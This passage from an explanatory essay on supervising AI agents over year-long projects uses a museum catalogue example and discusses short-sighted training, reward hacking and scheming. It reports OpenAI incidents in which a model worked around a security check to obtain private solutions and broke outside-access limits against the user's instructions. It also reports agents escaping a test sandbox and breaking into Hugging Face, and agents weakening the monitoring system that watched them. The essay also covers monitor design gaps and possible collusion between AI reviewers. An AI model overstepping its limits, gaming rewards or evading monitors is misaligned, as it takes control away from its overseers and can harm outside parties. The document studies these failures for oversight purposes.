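That is difficult for a reviewer who hasn't followed the project. In Byrnes's example, an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This might be an excellent question, but the reviewer may have to redo much of the design work herself to tell it apart from a thousand similar questions that lead nowhere.

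He thinks the problem is worse when the AI needs to find something out. Suppose the museum's AI asks for two days to read a donor's letters because it isn't sure whether the old database records dates of manufacture or of purchase. The registrar can judge whether she would be unsure herself, but she can't easily tell whether the AI is, since it may already know the answer from something it read in week 4. Her approval therefore teaches it to ask questions that seem sensible to her, which may not be the ones it most needs to answer.

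Somebody else suggested that such training would produce actions that only look useful, and Shah gave a partial reply. If an AI is booking a table and an inattentive reviewer approves a click on the restaurant's menu, the next sensible action is to go back, and the reviewer is unlikely to repeat the mistake straight away. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, though he didn't say how it would compare with one trained on outcomes. His reply works when each action is small and reversible, but a bad data format in week 2 is harder to undo.

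The museum's registrar is also better placed to judge the work than the reviewer Byrnes describes, who examines occasional steps in a project she hasn't followed. By week 12 the registrar has reviewed eleven weeks of work and knows the collection better than the AI does. His objection is stronger for the import programs, which the registrar can't read, and for a developer who has to find reviewers for thousands of practice projects. Byrnes said his criticism depended on how future AI would work and might not apply to systems based on language models.

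### What the AI would pursue over a year

Suppose a developer solves these problems and trains an AI that earns excellent ratings for single weeks. The museum then gives it fifty-two weeks of work. The AI might be pursuing a good rating each Friday, a good catalogue in December, or something else that coincided with good ratings, and all three would have looked the same to the developer during training.

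AIs with different goals could start to behave differently during the year. If the registrar goes on leave in the summer and her deputy approves everything, an AI that aims for good ratings has no reason to keep checking the names, while one that aims for a good catalogue still does. An AI that has come to value its own tidy list of names might do excellent work until the merger in week 20, and then keep finding reasons not to replace the list.

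Shah predicts that systems trained only on short stretches of activity will go for the short-term reward. If this is right, the AI is likely to disappoint the museum in ordinary ways, such as rushing work and writing flattering reports, and unlikely to pursue a plan of its own for months.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect otherwise in a report on *scheming*, where an AI pretends during training to share its developers' goals so that it can gain power later. He argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes the kind of goals that motivate scheming more likely, whether developers use long training episodes or short ones designed to encourage long-term optimisation. Foresight approval seems to use short episodes of this kind. The registrar rewards the AI in week 2 for caring about December, so it might learn to care about what happens after the review.

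Byrnes argues that this could happen because a reviewer's predictions are somewhat accurate, so an AI that wants particular long-term results will often choose actions that she rates highly. Training would reinforce that motive as long as it led to good ratings. Nothing would correct it until the AI had to choose between the result it wanted and her approval, and by then a capable AI might already be able to act on its own preference. Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the proposal Byrnes was criticising, agreed that this was possible but thought it noticeably less likely than trouble from directly rewarding an AI for outcomes that nobody intended.

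These arguments are about systems that nobody has yet observed for a year. Farquhar and colleagues tested their models on tasks of the same length as the ones in training, so their experiments can't show what a model would do over a longer period. One result is weak evidence that a model's behavior would depend on more than the reward. In one run of the loan task, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so ordinary training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it. The researchers think it was inclined to avoid the subject before this training began, and that the habit limited what it tried.

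If so, a week-trained AI may bring habits or goals from its earlier training to the museum. It could work carefully in ways the weekly ratings didn't require, as with the varied tests in the programming task, or it could pursue a goal that nobody wanted. The paper acknowledges that a model with a strong character might pursue multi-step hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

Short-sighted training can also lead to such a hack by accident. If the weak checking program happened to look better to the reviewer in week 3, the AI would learn to write it. In week 9 it would find that guesses passed and learn to guess. Neither choice would require planning, but the result would be the same as in ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for tricks, because few long schemes look good at every step by luck, but they can't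 rule it out. They also give an example in which an agent that looks two steps ahead gets a lower total score than one that looks only one step ahead. Shortening the horizon therefore doesn't always reduce the AI's long-run score or its opportunities to cheat.

The museum may not know which kind of training its AI had. OpenAI has described models that work on their own for days or weeks, but the museum can't tell from the length of a job how far back the developer passed reward during training. A supplier could also have used short-sighted training for one stage and ordinary training on longer projects for the next, and the registrar would see the same batch of records on Friday.

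## Reviewing the whole project as well as each week

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that checks on single actions failed to keep one of the company's own models within bounds. The unreleased model was built to work alone for very long periods, and employees were using it under supervision. On one task, it found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to get them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it began working around the check through steps that could each look acceptable. It explained this in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, so anyone who read the full record would have understood what it was doing.

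In another case, the user told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were for entrants to publish theirs. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up.

OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better, and it reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

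OpenAI tested the safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gave no catch rate, and the model didn't always repeat the same behaviour, so the comparison is loose. One of the missed actions would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if the command hadn't timed out, so its low rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks before it published the report.

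### Later monitoring at OpenAI

A more serious incident that July led OpenAI to extend its monitoring. Agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*.

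OpenAI described its expanded system on 29 October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, an AI reviewer checks an agent's recent work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up its context window, which is roughly the moment of a handoff. If the reviewer sees something suspicious, a second AI can read the agent's full record and reconstruct what happened.

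OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through this system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI notes that this was the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. In a real escape in September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later.

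This design may have a gap. The second AI reads the full record only after the first has objected to something recent, so if every turn looks acceptable, the full record might never be reviewed. The museum would have the same gap if the registrar reviewed the whole project only when a Friday's work looked wrong, so she should schedule those reviews in advance.

OpenAI has also added reviews of the models themselves. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has engaged four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety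 agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but the findings are not yet available.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for pausing the model but doubted that monitoring would work for long. If a model tends to get round its limits and keeps getting better at it, fixing each incident separately leaves the tendency in place. The registrar could make a similar mistake if she tidied up the AI's special rules every few months without asking why it kept adding them.

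### What fifty-two weekly reviews leave out

OpenAI's monitor checks for signs that a model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The museum's AI could follow every constraint all year and still produce a catalogue that visitors can't use, so a whole-project review also has to judge the quality of the work.

The registrar should begin by restating the overall aim from the original file, because part of it may be missing from the latest notes. She then asks the director and the curators whether they still want the same thing. Next, she compares the catalogue with what the museum had in January rather than with last week's version, because small changes can add up, as the land clearings in the Burren did.

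Next she adds up the small burdens, using the AI's list of special rules and the staff's timings of routine jobs. She also tests the parts together by running searches that need records from several months. A weekly review can include a few such searches, but the registrar will usually choose ones that suit that week's batch.

Finally, she reconsiders the strategy by asking which plan has the highest long-run value given the project's present state. She ignores the weeks already spent on the current plan but counts the time needed to convert the existing records against a new one.

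### A review every thirteen weeks

Suppose the registrar reviews the whole project at the end of weeks 13, 26, 39 and 52, and the AI adds 1,000 records a week. The table shows how her checks apply to the three ways the catalogue could pass every Friday review and still fail.

| Failure | Check that reveals it | First review that could find it | Work affected by then | Work affected by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
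| Names are surname first in week 6 but given name first from week 14 | Testing the parts together | Week 26 | 13,000 records | 39,000 records |
| Records are arranged by donor from week 2, but the public searches by place and maker | Reopening the strategy | Week 13 | 12,000 records | 51,000 records |
| The AI writes a new program for most oddities in the old database | Totalling the small costs and comparing with January | Week 13 | 10 programs | 40 programs |

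The registrar can't find the clash between names at the first review, because in week 13 the catalogue still uses only one order. But the registrar could prevent it by noticing that nobody had written down which order to use. By week 26 a program could reverse most of the 13,000 names in minutes, but someone would have to check the ones where it isn't clear which part is the surname.

She can find the problem with the donor arrangement in week 13 only if she has evidence of how people search. If the public can't use the catalogue until June, she could take twenty old enquiries from visitors and try to answer them with it. Otherwise she may not find out until week 26, when the AI has 25,000 records to rearrange. At 5,000 a week, that would take five weeks, with no new records added. The museum would end the year with 46,000 records arranged by place and maker instead of 51,000 arranged by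 donor. The smaller catalogue may be much more useful, but a registrar who counts new records each Friday would score those five weeks at zero.

To test the programs, she could ask a staff member to change one field in a copy of the catalogue and see what breaks. Ten programs make 45 pairs that might conflict, and forty make 780, so the clean-up is likely to grow faster than the number of programs.

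Whether thirteen weeks is the right interval depends on what the reviews cost. Suppose each one takes the registrar four days, the year brings three hidden errors at random times, and every week of work affected by an error takes her a day to put right. If each review finds all the errors made since the last, the totals are:

| Whole-project reviews | Days reviewing | Days repairing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
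| One, in December | 4 | 79.5 | 83.5 |
| Every 13 weeks | 16 | 21 | 37 |
| Every 4 weeks | 52 | 7.5 | 59.5 |

The best number of reviews rises with the square root of the number of errors, so four times as many errors would justify about twice as many reviews. The figures are invented, and a real review will miss things. The registrar should also hold a review early when the overall aim changes, as it does with the merger in week 20.

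### From more code to finished software

The registrar needs a separate measure of finished results, because a large increase in activity may add much less to what people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers from a year earlier, and compared how each group's output changed. These were the differences 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

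| What they counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. The figure for commits adds together separate estimates for autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone. The figure for releases includes only the first two, because agents that work alone can't publish a release. The change in releases also differed widely between tools. Releases rose by 29 per cent among people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code, but the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

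Usage rose even less. By April 2026, Apple's App Store was receiving about 100,000 new apps a month, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 before. But total usage of new apps in their first three months did not rise on the App Store, Google Play or the Chrome Web Store. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues think human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code, holds back the gains. They infer this from a simplified model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with people's effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 per cent if people put in no more effort. The same values predict much smaller gains at the middle stages than the agents working alongside programmers produced.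 The researchers conclude that these agents help directly with the later work, but the mismatch could also mean the model is wrong.

The study does not establish why releases rose so little. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and adopters of Docker, which contains no AI, also made 23 per cent more commits. Some of the increase among AI adopters may therefore reflect busy periods. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, and they couldn't tell whether people avoided the apps because the apps were poor or had simply never come across them.

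At the museum, the number of new records is like the number of commits, and a visitor finding the right object is closer to a finished result. If the AI triples the number of records and successful searches rise by a third, the registrar knows something is limiting the benefit, but she still has to find out whether it is how the records are arranged, her own reviewing or a lack of public interest.

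### Three uses for the outcome

Rewarding the AI for the results of whole projects would restore the incentive that short-sighted training removed. A developer may want to do so because those results include effects that no reviewer predicted, which makes them the best evidence of whether the weeks added up. But even a reward for the state of the catalogue in week 13 would restore the incentive. The weak checking program in week 3 and the guessed dates in week 9 both come before then, so the AI would again earn reward for combining them.

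The registrar can instead use outcomes to stop the project or change the plan. If the search test goes badly in week 26, she has the AI rearrange the records, and nobody adjusts its training. Judging from how short-sighted training works, this should leave the AI's incentives unchanged, provided the developer doesn't collect her reports as training data. OpenAI showed that a developer can stop a model and rebuild its safeguards when it paused its long-running model, but it didn't test whether using outcomes this way leaves a model's incentives unchanged.

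Selection could bring back a weaker form of the incentive. Suppose a developer runs twenty versions of an AI on practice catalogues and keeps the one with the best result in December. None of the versions was rewarded for the outcome, but one that happens to cheat successfully is more likely to be kept.

Reviewers can also learn from outcomes. By week 13 the registrar has seen ten weeks of repairs caused by the quick data format, and on her next project she can give such a format a low rating in the week the AI proposes it. Her approval would still come before anyone knew how that project turned out, so the AI would gain nothing by influencing the later weeks. But if guessed dates made the first catalogue look complete, she might conclude that weak checking programs lead to good results and start approving them. Somebody would have to audit the outcomes before she learned from them.

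The evidence on training reviewers comes from games and is not very encouraging. In Heath's version of the camera game, approval learned from earlier runs prevented cheating, but the agent rarely did the job. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to rate with more foresight in one game, but found that the training had no such effect in another. A museum would also learn slowly, because it would have only four whole-project reviews a year.

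The strongest evidence is against training the AI directly on outcomes, because reward hacking returned in MONA's loan experiment when approval depended on simulated results. That experiment had two steps, so applying its result to a year-long project is an extrapolation, though a longer project gives the AI more opportunities for reward hacking. Training on outcomes is attractive because the AI could learn good strategies whose value no reviewer would see in advance.

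The museum can get most of the benefit by using outcomes to re-plan, since it mainly cares about this catalogue. A developer has a harder choice, because reviewers who never learn from outcomes will keep making the same mistakes. Training the reviewers on audited results seems a reasonable compromise, but it is unproven over a project of this length.

### The reviewer's time, other AIs and changing aims

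Four reviews of four days each take 16 days, on top of fifty-two Fridays. In Demirer and colleagues' model, work that an AI produces by itself counts only as far as people have time to review it:

usable output = the smaller of (AI output) and (φ × hours of review)

where φ is the amount of work a person can review in an hour. If the registrar can review 125 records an hour and has eight hours on Friday, she can approve 1,000. An AI that produces 3,000 adds nothing more unless she finds more time or reviews less carefully. When she is busy, she will probably postpone the whole-project review first, because next week's work can begin without it.

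Another AI could read a year of notes and programs much faster than she could. It could list every special rule, look for conflicts and suggest searches. But the best AI judges in Rahman and colleagues' study located the first mistake in only about a third of failed runs. An AI reviewer might also collude with the AI it is reviewing. Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, accepts that this is a concern. He says the company uses its most powerful models as monitors and checks every run with several monitors, including older models.

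An AI can also weaken the system that monitors it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its monitoring system during two internal coding tasks and that the company had no satisfying explanation (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The museum should therefore keep the reviewing AI's instructions and the search test where the working AI can't edit them.

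A second AI also can't decide what the museum's aim should be. The registrar has to distinguish a proper change of aim from gradual drift, and the two can look alike in the notes. She could keep every version of the aim in one file, with the date, the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. If the director approved "include the other museum's collection" in week 20, that is a proper change. If "clear the remaining boxes" has replaced the original aim and nobody remembers deciding that, the project has drifted.

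In week 26, she should judge the plan for the remaining weeks by the current aim, and the AI's earlier choices by the aim it had at the time. The original record numbers may have been a sound choice in January even if they are useless after the merger. If she marked them down for becoming useless, she would teach herself, and perhaps later an AI, to avoid choices that were right when they were made.

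The catalogue may also change what she wants. After six months of searching by donor, she may find the arrangement natural and stop noticing how badly it serves visitors. So someone who hasn't worked on the project should also try the searches, starting from a visitor's question and without the registrar's help.
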